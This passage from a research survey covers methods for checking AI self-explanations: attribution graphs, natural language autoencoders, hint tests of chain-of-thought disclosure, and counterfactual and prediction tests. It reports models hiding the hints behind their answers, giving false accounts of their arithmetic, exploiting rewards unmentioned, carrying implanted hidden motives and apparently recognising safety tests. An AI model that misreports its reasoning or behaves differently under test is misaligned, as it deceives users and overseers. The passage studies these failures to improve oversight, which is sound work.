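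Restricting which explanations are permitted, such as to the simplest that fit, reduces underspecification. Overdetermination requires more targeted interventions, such as blocking both routes at once. More generally, the paper proposes that researchers treat every explanation as a surrogate, a simpler model that stands in for the network on a particular set of questions. They should state those questions, the permitted form of the explanation and the measure of error, and report how uncertain the result is. They should also run the same analysis on comparison networks, such as copies with random weights or checkpoints from early in training. For probing, a comparison with random networks removed some false discoveries and substantially reduced the remaining effects.

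The paper calls this comparison a low bar and leaves open which questions about a network have a unique answer. It considers an explanation useful if it correctly predicts what the network will do and how to change it, even if it is not the one true explanation. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on models' internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report similar calls for claims that other researchers can falsify and reproduce. They add that it is unclear whether current methods are sufficient for the most important safety failures.

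### Attribution graphs and the Dallas test

Researchers can test an attribution graph's predictions by changing the model's activations and watching its output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, developed the current version of the method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). A language model alternates between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and MLP layers, which process the information at each token. The researchers train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to predict the output of the MLP layers using a small number of active features. They then substitute the transcoder for the MLP layers to get a replacement model with features that people can try to label.

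The replacement model is only a rough copy of the original. For a small test model with 18 layers, the best version chose the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts, in a sample that excluded the easiest cases, where the original was at least 80% confident. To study one prompt, the researchers copy the attention patterns from the original and add a correction wherever the features fail to reproduce its activity. The corrected model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, but the corrections guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the two models work the same way. This is a version of Rudin's objection to explaining one model with another.

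The attribution graph is a diagram of the corrected model. Its nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the possible outputs and the corrections, which have no interpretation. The strength of the arrow from feature s to feature t is

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is how active s is and w(s→t) is the weight of the connection between them. With the attention patterns held fixed, the arrows that enter a feature add up to its total input. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program removes the nodes and arrows with little influence on the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the share of behaviour explained by 20%. Hundreds of nodes often remain, and researchers group those with related meanings by hand to obtain a readable diagram.

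*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. When prompted for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model correctly answered "Austin". It could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, or worked out the state first. The graph showed "Dallas" features activating "Texas" features, which combined with "say a capital" features to promote "Austin". It also showed a more direct route from Dallas to Austin.

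After settling on their labels and groups of features, the researchers tested them on the original model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, the model gave answers that were not capitals. They also used a prompt about Oakland to find the features for California. When they replaced the "Texas" features in the Dallas prompt with these, the model answered "Sacramento".

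The swap is strong evidence because it could easily have failed. Šekrst and Geld point out that the features come from the transcoder but the answer "Sacramento" comes from the original model, so if the transcoder were misleading, the predicted effects would tend not to occur. The test is weaker for changes within the network, because the intervention holds some activations at set values, which makes certain effects match the graph automatically. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the output. The swap also does not show how much the direct route contributed to the original answer.

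The same method showed that a model's explanation of its own arithmetic was false. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, the graph showed two parallel calculations. One estimated the size of the answer, using a feature for sums near 92. The other worked out the last digit, using a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which gives a last digit of 5. Together they produced 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The graph for this longer conversation contained the same features and no sign of carrying.

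Lindsey and colleagues attribute the difference to training, in which the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in text but learned to add through adjustments that improved its predictions. The explanation is highly plausible, since it describes the method taught in schools. The evidence that it is unfaithful depends on the graph, which has some independent support. The same last-digit feature was active when the model predicted the year in a citation to volume 36 of a journal, where the right answer, 1995, is 1959 plus 36. Replacing that feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9 changed the prediction to 1998, as expected.

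These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues report "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts" they tried, and say that this is hard to quantify precisely. The researchers judged for themselves what counted as insight, and even the successful graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The graphs also do not explain attention, so they show what information moved between tokens but not why the model moved it. For a French prompt that asked for the opposite of "small", the graph missed a crucial step that changed which tokens the model attended to. In July 2025 Anthropic published a way to add attention to the graphs, and a small artificial example in which transcoders misrepresent the original mechanism.

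An attribution graph also explains only one token at a time. In a medical example, the model suggested asking a pregnant patient about visual disturbances. Features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, had promoted that answer, although the prompt did not mention the condition. Suppressing those features led the model to ask about a symptom of a different disease. A doctor could use such a finding, but the manager's page of advice has hundreds of tokens. Someone would have to choose which tokens to trace, build a graph for each and check the results.

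### Describing activations in English

Natural language autoencoders produce text that needs no separate labelling. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced them in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. The method uses two modified copies of the model under study. A verbalizer receives one activation, h, in place of a word in its prompt and writes a short description, z, in English. A reconstructor reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the average of

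‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the rebuilt activation. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, in which descriptions that lead to a smaller error earn a higher reward.

This formula does not require z to be readable. In early experiments that started from unmodified copies, some runs produced garbled text even as reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore first train both copies on summaries by another model, Claude Opus 4.5. They ask it to imagine what a language model would be thinking at the end of a passage. They also penalise the verbalizer for moving far from the style of these summaries. After training on the summaries alone, the system explains about 30 to 40% of the variance in the activations, and full training raises this to 60 to 80%.

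Several experiments suggest that the descriptions contain real information about the model. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku often chooses a rhyme before it begins a line of verse. When Claude Opus 4.6, a newer model, reached the end of a line about a carrot, the description of its activation mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's activation. The model changed its rhyme as intended in about half of the attempts.

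Descriptions have also led to discoveries that researchers could confirm by other means. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned the user's supposed native language long before the model began to write in it. This led researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response.

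Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports another test, in which an automated investigator had to uncover a hidden motive that Anthropic had trained into a model. Without access to the training data that had implanted the motive, the investigator succeeded only 12 to 15% of the time with the paper's new tool and less than 3% of the time with other interpretability tools. Success also depended on which layer the investigator read, and descriptions from a later layer did not mention the motive.

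Anthropic has also used the tool to look for signs that a model recognises a safety test without mentioning it. In a test of destructive behaviour during coding, the tool's descriptions referred to an evaluation in 16% of transcripts, although the model never did so in its output. In ordinary use of Claude, the figure was below 1%. The rate of such descriptions fell when researchers made test prompts more realistic and rose when they pushed the model's activations towards awareness of testing. Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state differs between tests and ordinary use, but the state may represent artificial wording or a familiar test format. None of the experiments shows that it is a belief about being tested.

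The descriptions often contain false statements. One quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" from a prompt that did not include it. Another, for a passage about Korean history, named a historical source that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were more often true than specific details, and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens were more reliable. However, the rate of false statements stayed roughly constant during training. The researchers advise reading the descriptions for themes and checking important findings with another method. Readers can catch errors about the prompt by reading it, but they have no text to check statements about the model's reasoning against.

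### Why accurate reconstruction can leave a description false

Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstructing an activation from a description requires only that the description identify the activation, which it can do without describing what the activation does. A library shelf mark, for example, identifies a particular book without describing its contents.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that no reconstruction score can guarantee what a reader will learn from the descriptions. Suppose the verbalizer swaps the words "promotion" and "demotion" in every description, and the reconstructor swaps them back before reading. The rebuilt activations don't change, so neither does any reconstruction score, but a manager who reads the descriptions in ordinary English is misinformed.

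The proof does not establish how often this happens in practice. Training on English summaries makes such an extreme case unlikely, but it also makes the result depend on those summaries. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports an experiment that started the training from entirely implausible statements. The system reached nearly the same reconstruction accuracy as usual, yet 99.3% of the statements it produced were implausible.

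In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) replaced individual statements with false alternatives and measured the effect on reconstruction. The system, a public one for the open model Qwen2.5-7B, scored 0.84, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Replacing a statement noticeably changed that score for only about 2% of 1,517 specific statements. Dingeto treats the 2% as a lower bound, because the reconstructor often did not respond to content that the activation was known to contain. But reconstruction still worked after paraphrasing and failed when Dingeto masked the main content words, which suggests that the score mostly reflects the gist of the text.

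Dingeto also trained small systems on artificial data and found private codes in all five standard runs, meaning false wordings that the reconstructor relied on but a separately trained reconstructor could make little use of. The evidence for such codes in larger systems is mixed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French reduced accuracy only slightly. Denamganaï found signs of a private code in one of two public systems, but it did not explain the main failure in either.

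That failure appeared when Denamganaï tested whether a reader could use the descriptions to tell a true account of a conversation from false ones. Each test included one true account and several fluent alternatives with one or two details changed. A language model judge that read the descriptions scored 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B, on a scale where 0% is the score with shuffled evidence and 100% is a perfect ranking. It scored 92 to 100% when it read the conversation itself. The descriptions were much better at showing which conversation an activation came from, as one would expect from Šekrst and Geld's distinction between identifying and describing.

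A description of a model's activations is unnecessary for facts already in the conversation. The tool would be more valuable if it could reveal something the model represents but does not report, and some evidence suggests it can. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, a book's period, and an essay writer's native language. For almost every wording of the question, the model was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the original text. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better from the text alone, so the advantage may be specific to weaker models.

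Bazzani and Mossing also found direct evidence that descriptions can become less useful while reconstruction improves. Every ability they measured improved early in training. Later, the descriptions became less informative about a book's period and about the methods behind answers to mathematics problems, even as reconstruction kept improving. A brief final stage that rewarded true statements and penalised false ones made the descriptions substantially more accurate, but when they applied these rewards throughout training, the text became vague and full of hedges. Dingeto's alternative is to train the original model so that chosen content stays readable, which would no longer be a purely post-hoc method.

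Another successor method describes how further training changes a model's activations. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), it recovered the secret word from most of the models trained to conceal one, but it was worse than the best existing methods at detecting harmful changes in a model's behaviour.

Descriptions of activations have been least successful at identifying what caused an answer. Denamganaï gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint in the prompt, to see whether the hint changed the answer. A simple probe could detect the hint's influence in the activations of both Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B, but the English descriptions of those activations never mentioned the hint.

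## Experiments that change a cause and check whether the explanation mentions it

Denamganaï's hint experiment used a design that researchers had developed to study what models write about their own answers. They add something to a prompt or remove something from it, then see whether the answer changes. If it does, they know one cause of the new answer and can check whether the model's self-explanation or chain of thought mentions it. The test doesn't require access to activations, so anyone who can read the model's text can run it.

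### One trial, from prompt to score

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used 498 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, and GPQA Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions. Suppose a model correctly answers B to one of them. A program picks a wrong option at random, say C, and asks the question again with an added sentence saying that a Stanford professor favours C. If the model stays with B or moves to D, the trial does not count. If it moves to C, the program treats the hint as the cause. Another language model then reads the chain of thought and judges whether the reasoning openly relies on the professor's opinion. The score for a set of trials is

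disclosure rate = (moves to the hinted answer that the reasoning acknowledges) / (all moves to the hinted answer)

Some of these changes of answer may happen by chance. Young used the least random setting, and other researchers also measure how often the model picks the hinted option without a hint and subtract that rate.

### From biased prompts to reasoning models

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues introduced the use of planted biases to study chains of thought. Some of their prompts contained worked examples whose answers followed a positional pattern, and others attributed an answer to an expert. According to Young, these features changed the models' answers, but the reasoning never mentioned them.

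In the same year, Lanham and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, changed the reasoning text instead of the prompt. They cut it short, inserted a mistake and let the model continue, reworded it, or replaced it with dots. In their main model, an assistant with 175 billion parameters, the chain of thought changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions and more than 60% of the time on algebra problems. Dots did not improve accuracy, so the benefit of reasoning probably did not come from extra computing time. Rewording barely affected accuracy, so the benefit probably did not come from a code hidden in the phrasing either. On seven of eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than the larger one did, perhaps because a more capable model needs the text less. But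 reasoning that has no effect on an answer can still correctly describe how the model reached it, and Lanham and colleagues had no independent record of the real process to compare it with.

Developers have since trained "reasoning models" to write long chains of thought before they answer. Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested two of them with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Chains of thought that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not obviously explain the omissions. According to Young, they also found that further training on correct answers raised the disclosure rate only modestly before it levelled off. When training taught a model to exploit hints for reward, its reasoning mentioned them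 less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the six-hint test on 12 open-weight models, whose parameters are public. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged them in 69.7% of those cases. Rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had little to do with the size of the model. The kind of hint mattered more:

| Hint | Answers changed | Disclosure rate |
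|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 650 | 35.5% |
| A professor favours this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Hidden data in the question lists this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The remaining hint put the wrong answer in position A. It changed only 186 answers, and Young left it out of the rates because it added no text that could be cited in the reasoning.

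These percentages depend heavily on the details of the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here, almost double its rate in 2025. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a more generous definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. The choice of judge also matters. A second method, which searched for key phrases and referred unclear cases to three other models, gave an overall rate of 82.6% and a rate of 97.3% for the professor. A phrase search counts a chain of thought that names the professor as disclosure, even if it doesn't give the professor's opinion as a reason.

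People who use a chat assistant often read only the final answer. By a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and 0%. The prompt asked the models only to select an option, so it was reasonable for them to give no reasons in the final answer, though Young describes the gap as suppression. The gap still matters to the manager with the personnel file, who might see only the assistant's page of advice.

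### Repeats on the models of 2026

The newest repeat of the experiment, by Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model received 60 science questions that it could usually answer correctly. Simple hints stated a wrong answer, while complex hints required the model to apply a rule, such as a piece of arithmetic, to find the suggested answer.

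All eleven models followed simple hints more often than chance would explain, often without mentioning them. To measure this unmentioned influence, the researchers took the share of questions on which a model followed the hint without mentioning it and subtracted the share on which it chose the same option with no hint. With simple hints, the difference ranged from 3 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B and Nvidia's Nemotron3-120B to 38 for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, it fell close to zero for most models and to 5 points for GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed complex hints often, but it nearly always mentioned them in its reasoning.

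This pattern supports an argument that Emmons and colleagues made in 2025 from tests on Google's Gemini models. They argued that if a model can't work something out without writing down intermediate steps, those steps have to appear in its chain of thought. The standard hint, a sentence about a professor, requires no such steps, so tests that use it may exaggerate how much a model could leave out of its reasoning on a hard task. However, when a model ignored a complex hint, Dhoot and colleagues could not tell whether it had failed to decode the hint or had become less willing to use it after spelling it out.

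They also found that how often a model follows hints is separate from how often it discloses them. Gemini 3 Flash followed simple hints most often but disclosed them at an average rate, while GPT-5.5 followed them moderately often and disclosed them least.

### Causes that nobody planted

Planted hints are unusual in prompts, and ordinary influences may work differently. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for omissions without adding hints. They wrote 4,834 pairs of yes-or-no questions. The second question in each pair reversed the first, so the correct answer to exactly one of them was yes. In one pair, the first question was whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and the second was whether the salt flat is south of the river. Gemini 2.5 Flash compared hemispheres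 and correctly answered no to the first question. It usually answered no to the second as well, and in one response it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

The researchers asked each of 15 models every question ten times. They flagged a pair if accuracy differed by at least 50 percentage points between the two questions and the errors matched the model's general leaning towards yes or no on that type of comparison. The models' reasoning gave facts and arguments but didn't mention the leaning. GPT-4o-mini had the highest share of flagged pairs, at 13.49%, while DeepSeek-R1 had 0.37% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a low limit on reasoning length, had 0.04%. These figures are shares of all question pairs, whereas the disclosure rates in the hint experiments count only answers that a hint changed, so comparing the two can't show that omissions are rare in normal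 use.

A different wording could also lead a model to recall different facts, which would be a mistake rather than rationalisation. In a typical model, 18% of the flagged pairs showed a switch of argument without a change in the facts recalled. The evidence of rationalisation is weaker for the rest.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tests language models' decisions on job, loan or university applications. The system has a language model read a few applications and suggest features that might affect a decision. For each feature, it then writes two versions of many applications, one with the feature and one without, and compares the tested model's decisions. It reports the feature if the decisions lean significantly in one direction and the model's reasoning cites the feature in at most 30% of the cases where the decision flipped.

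Claude Sonnet 4 rejected a loan application but approved a copy that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It treated the applicant's debt as an insurmountable problem when rejecting the original, but found that good credit outweighed the same debt when approving the copy. One flipped decision is weak evidence, because any small edit might change the outcome of a borderline case. Across 2,500 applications, however, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in 12.4% of the flipped cases.

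Five of the seven models favoured women in the hiring task without saying so, and five favoured applicants with names or affiliations associated with Black Americans. The effects were about 3 to 5 points. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned such factors far more often than the others, sometimes only to dismiss them. The system can't find a feature that nobody suggests, and some of its edits may change more than the intended feature. People must also decide whether an unmentioned influence is unfair. Even so, the system comes close to what the lawyer in the personnel case needs. Running many files with different signs of age through the assistant could show whether age shifts its verdicts on average, but not whether age decided this employee's case.

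### Removing the words that a model calls important

A self-explanation can also be tested by removing the words it cites. If those words determined the model's answer, the model should not be able to reach the same answer without them. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, asked a model to classify a text and then list the words without which it could not do so. They replaced those words with a "redacted" label and submitted the text again in a new conversation, so that the earlier reply could not influence the new one. The explanation passed if the model answered "unknown".

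They tested two other forms of explanation in the same way. In one, the model itself blanked out the important words. In the other, it wrote a counterfactual, an edited text that should get the opposite answer. For instance, Llama 2 rejected a candidate for a software job and suggested changing the degree on the résumé from biology to computer science. In a new conversation, it accepted the edited résumé, so that explanation passed.

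The results varied by model, task and form of explanation. The largest Llama 2 model produced reliable counterfactuals for the sentiment of film reviews, but not for reading comprehension or for judging whether one text implied another. Its lists of important words worked on the implication task and on one simple set of questions, but not on film reviews. Mistral, a tenth of that model's size, was much better than the others at listing the words that mattered in film reviews. Falcon's larger version did best when it blanked out the words itself. Rephrasing the requests to Llama 2 made little difference. All these models date from 2023, but Arcuschin and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Mayne and colleagues in which models still could not reliably write minimal counterfactuals, and changed either too much or too little.

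A pass is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model would pass if it blanked out the whole text, or if it picked out the words a person would be likely to find important and happened to classify texts as a person would. A failure is also ambiguous, because a different request might have produced a better explanation. If the manager deleted the missed promotion and the assistant still answered "likely" in a new chat, its explanation would be incomplete at best. As with occlusion, the promotion might still be one of two sufficient causes.

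### Limits of scoring by mention

These tests all check whether an explanation mentions a known cause. They can show that the explanation omits that cause, but not that it is complete, because the answer may have had other causes that nobody varied. For example, a chain of thought that mentions the professor could still omit the effect of the options' order.

The usual score also ignores false admissions. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, point out that an inserted word may or may not change the answer, and the explanation may or may not mention it, giving four outcomes. Hint tests usually count only the two in which the answer changed, so a model whose explanations attributed every answer to a hint would get a perfect score. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) raises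 a similar concern about editing activations to increase disclosure, noting that the hint may have played no part in many of the answers.

Cheah and colleagues measure the correlation between whether an insertion changes the answer and whether the explanation mentions it, across all four outcomes. They also rewarded two small models for mentioning an insertion exactly when it had changed the answer, which raised the correlation from near zero to as much as 0.66. However, models trained on random inserted words improved little or not at all on inserted user opinions. Training a model to disclose influences may therefore teach it to report one kind but not others.

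Researchers can score disclosure only when a model follows a hint, so they also have fewer cases to score as models improve and ignore more hints. Dhoot and colleagues tested OLMo-3 after successive stages of its training. The model followed hints most after training on example responses, and less after each later stage. The share of followed hints that it failed to mention rose in the stage right after the example responses and stayed higher. When few cases remain, the omission rate becomes very uncertain. If a model followed a hint on only five of Young's 498 questions and disclosed it each time, a true omission rate as high as 45% would still be compatible with that result at the usual 95% confidence level.

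The results for GPT-5.5 show that the signal has not disappeared yet, and small open models are even easier to sway. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) found that hints shifted these models' answers even when the prompt credited the hint to a dog or warned that the source was unreliable. One proposed remedy is to score explanations by how well they help someone predict the model's other answers, a measure that does not depend on a hint changing the answer.

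### Incomplete but informative reasoning

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that hint tests count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. They argue that any readable account of a network must leave things out, so a chain of thought that omits the hint may still report reasoning the model used.

They began with three small models whose reasoning did not mention the hint in at least 80% of the answers that the hint had changed. They then applied Lanham and colleagues' test to these cases, replacing the reasoning with dots. In many settings this changed more than 20% of the answers, and in one it changed 60%. The reasoning had therefore contributed to those answers, even though it did not mention the hint.

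Another experiment separated the hint's direct effect from its effect through the reasoning. Let x be the question, c the reasoning written without a hint, and c′ the reasoning written with one. The effect through the reasoning is the average of

p(x, c′) − p(x, c)

where p is the probability of the hinted answer. The hint is absent from the prompt in both terms, so any difference comes from the reasoning text. For the professor's opinion, the difference was clearly above zero in all three small models, even though they used only reasoning that did not mention the hint. This is good evidence that the reasoning was more than decoration added to a settled answer. It also means that a hint can bend an argument without leaving a trace that a reader would recognise.

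Zaman and Srivastava's third argument is weaker. They sampled many chains of thought for each question and measured how often at least one mentioned the hint. For Gemma 3, a small Google model, at least one of 16 samples mentioned the professor's opinion on nearly 90% of questions. But 16 samples would give about the same result if each independently had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, and most users see one explanation. Taking more samples hardly raised the small models' rates for the other two kinds of hint. The automated judge was also poor, since only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, although the results of the dots test held when the researchers kept only reasoning that contained no words from the hint.

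Both sides can be right, because they use the explanation for different purposes. Someone checking for a hidden influence needs the explanation to name it, while someone checking an argument needs only the steps that affected the answer, and can learn from an error in them even if the explanation is incomplete. Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) concluded that chains of thought are better for discounting unreliable answers than for certifying sound ones. For example, if the assistant's reasoning misstates the employee's six years of service as six months, the manager has good reason to reject the verdict, but the heading "Retention risk review" may still have decided the verdict even if every step is correct. Using chains of thought to discount answers may also become harder. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that they will reveal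 less as models become more capable.

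## Experiments that test whether an explanation predicts behaviour

Hint tests can show that a self-explanation omits a known cause, but they do not measure how much a reader can learn about the model from what the explanation includes. In *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, Sarkar (2024) argued that self-explanations are not explanations. When a user asks a model why it gave an answer, the model runs again and predicts another series of tokens. That run does not look up the parameters, training data or activations that produced the answer, so Sarkar concluded that the new text cannot describe them. Sarkar described self-explanations as "outputs like any other" and proposed calling them "exoplanations" because they originate outside the process they appear to describe. The argument also applies when the user requests the answer and the explanation in a single prompt.

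Sarkar worried mainly about misplaced confidence. New York lawyers filed a brief that cited made-up court cases from ChatGPT. They had tried to verify the cases by asking ChatGPT, which replied that they were real. Sarkar suggested that when a user asks for reasons, an assistant should give a disclaimer and then arguments for and against its answer, which could still help the user think critically.

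The argument depends on a model having no access to how it produced an answer, which is doubtful. The same parameters generate the answer and the explanation, and within one conversation the model's attention layers can use its activations for earlier tokens. Only experiments can show whether a model uses those activations to explain its answer.

Experiments can also test a consequence of Sarkar's view. If a self-explanation is merely text in the form of a justification, it should not help a reader predict the model's behaviour any more than another author's justification of the same answer would. Such experiments test only part of the claim, because an explanation can help a reader predict behaviour without describing the model's mechanism.

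### Scoring an explanation by the predictions it allows

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured how much self-explanations improve simulatability, which is how well an observer can predict a model's behaviour. One of their tasks closely resembles the manager's. A model reads a short profile of an employee, including pay, length of service and commute, predicts whether the employee will leave soon, and explains why. The researchers then choose a second profile that differs in one or two features. Another model, the predictor, sees both profiles and the first model's answer about the first employee. It guesses the first model's answer about the second employee, once without the explanation and once with it.

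The score is the normalized simulatability gain:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise a predictor's accuracy from 0.70 to 0.78, the gain is 0.08 / 0.30, or about 27%, which is the share of the predictor's errors that the explanations remove. A gain of 0 means the explanations did not help, and a negative gain means they made the predictions worse.

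The researchers tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. Six datasets were tables about employees, incomes, bank customers, heart disease, diabetes and breast cancer. For these, the second question in each pair came from a real row of the table, which avoided impossible combinations of features. The seventh dataset consisted of dilemmas for self-driving cars. Five predictor models made the guesses, and the researchers averaged their results.

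Explanations helped predictors for all 18 models, with gains of 11 to 37%. The table gives five examples. Its last column shows how often all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. The researchers call such explanations highly misleading.

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalized gain | Highly misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
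| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

Very small models explained themselves worst, but beyond a modest size there was no clear trend. Gemma 3 4B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, had the highest gain. The Qwen 3 models' final explanations helped predictors more than the models' chains of thought did, although the chains of thought were five times as long. The commercial models' explanations helped more when the model expressed high confidence in its answer, but across all the models, high-confidence answers were no more likely to be right.

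Chance accounts for only part of the remaining errors. A model that answers the same question differently on different runs cannot be predicted perfectly, so the researchers ran two models repeatedly to find the limit. For Qwen 3 32B, a predictor that always knew the model's most common answer would have achieved a gain of 78%, compared with the 36% achieved with the model's explanations.

Some of the gain came from correcting a bias in the predictors. When the first model's answer stayed the same, predictors without the explanation wrongly predicted a change in 17 to 39% of cases, depending on the predictor. With the explanation, they made this error in 12 to 20% of cases. The researchers count this as a benefit of explanations, but any firm defence of the original answer might have had a similar effect. The two strongest predictors also gained less from explanations, which raised their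 accuracy by about 5 percentage points, compared with 11 or 12 for the other three.

### When the stated principle fails

The average gain was 43% on the diabetes questions but only 6% on the self-driving dilemmas. On the dilemmas, explanations by Gemma 3 12B had a gain of −30%, so predictors would have done better without them. Explanations by two models also had low gains, of 3% and 9%, on a separate set of written questions about social stereotypes.

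In one dilemma, a car with failed brakes could continue into a concrete barrier and kill the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose the barrier and explained that "maintaining the current trajectory" is generally better than swerving. When the researchers swapped the genders, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve, breaking the principle it had just stated. Both choices killed the men and spared the women. Claude Opus 4.5 made the same two choices after stating a similar principle.

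Each model answered each question only once, so this pair of answers may partly reflect chance. In another dilemma, GPT-5.2 described its choice as arbitrary. The method cannot score such an explanation, because that would require many answers to the same question. The count of highly misleading explanations is also imprecise, because it includes every case in which all five predictors were wrong when given the explanation, even if they would have been wrong without it.

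The researchers looked for signs that models were hiding the influence of sensitive characteristics. On the income questions, misleading explanations were no more common when race, sex or age changed, but were more common when education changed. The researchers conclude that models mostly have trouble describing how they use relevant information. In one troubling case, though, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white, never-married manager earned more than $50,000 and called her occupation the dominant factor, then gave the opposite answer for a Black, divorced woman with the same job. Its first explanation mentioned neither race nor marital status, although it is unclear from this example which of the two changed the answer.

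### Asking for the smallest change

Models do much worse when they have to say exactly what would change their answer. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested seven models on simplified questions about income, house prices and heart disease. Each question had only two to four features, so the researchers could record a model's answer to every possible combination (between 1,600 and 1,936 per dataset). They then asked the model for a counterfactual, a version of the question that would get the other answer, and checked it against the recorded answers.

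A useful counterfactual must change the answer with as small an edit as possible. Mayne, in a blog post also called *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, gives the example of a patient with a systolic blood pressure of 135 whom a model classifies as at high risk of heart disease. Suppose the model's answer changes to low risk at 110. If the model gives a doctor 80 as a reading that would have changed its answer, the counterfactual is true but not very informative. If it gives 125, the doctor may prescribe a drug to lower the pressure slightly, but the model will still classify the patient as high risk.

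When the researchers did not limit the size of the edit, the models nearly always gave counterfactuals that worked, but the edits were much larger than necessary. All the counterfactuals from OpenAI's o3 worked, but on house prices they overshot the nearest successful edit by an average of 42% of the full range of the data. To turn a cheap house into an expensive one, o3 often chose the largest house in the dataset, with 10,000 square feet and the maximum number of every kind of room.

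When the researchers asked for the smallest edit that would change the answer, the models usually changed too little. On the income questions, the share of counterfactuals that changed the answer fell from 97% to 36%. Across all models and datasets, only 15% of counterfactuals matched the smallest successful edit. More capable models were not consistently better.

The researchers ruled out the explanation that the models could not compare the sizes of different edits, because the reasoning models did this almost perfectly in a separate test. They also ruled out that the models' answers were too unstable to have a clear boundary, because 91% of Llama 3.3 70B's failed counterfactuals on the income task also failed under all 50 alternative wordings of the question.

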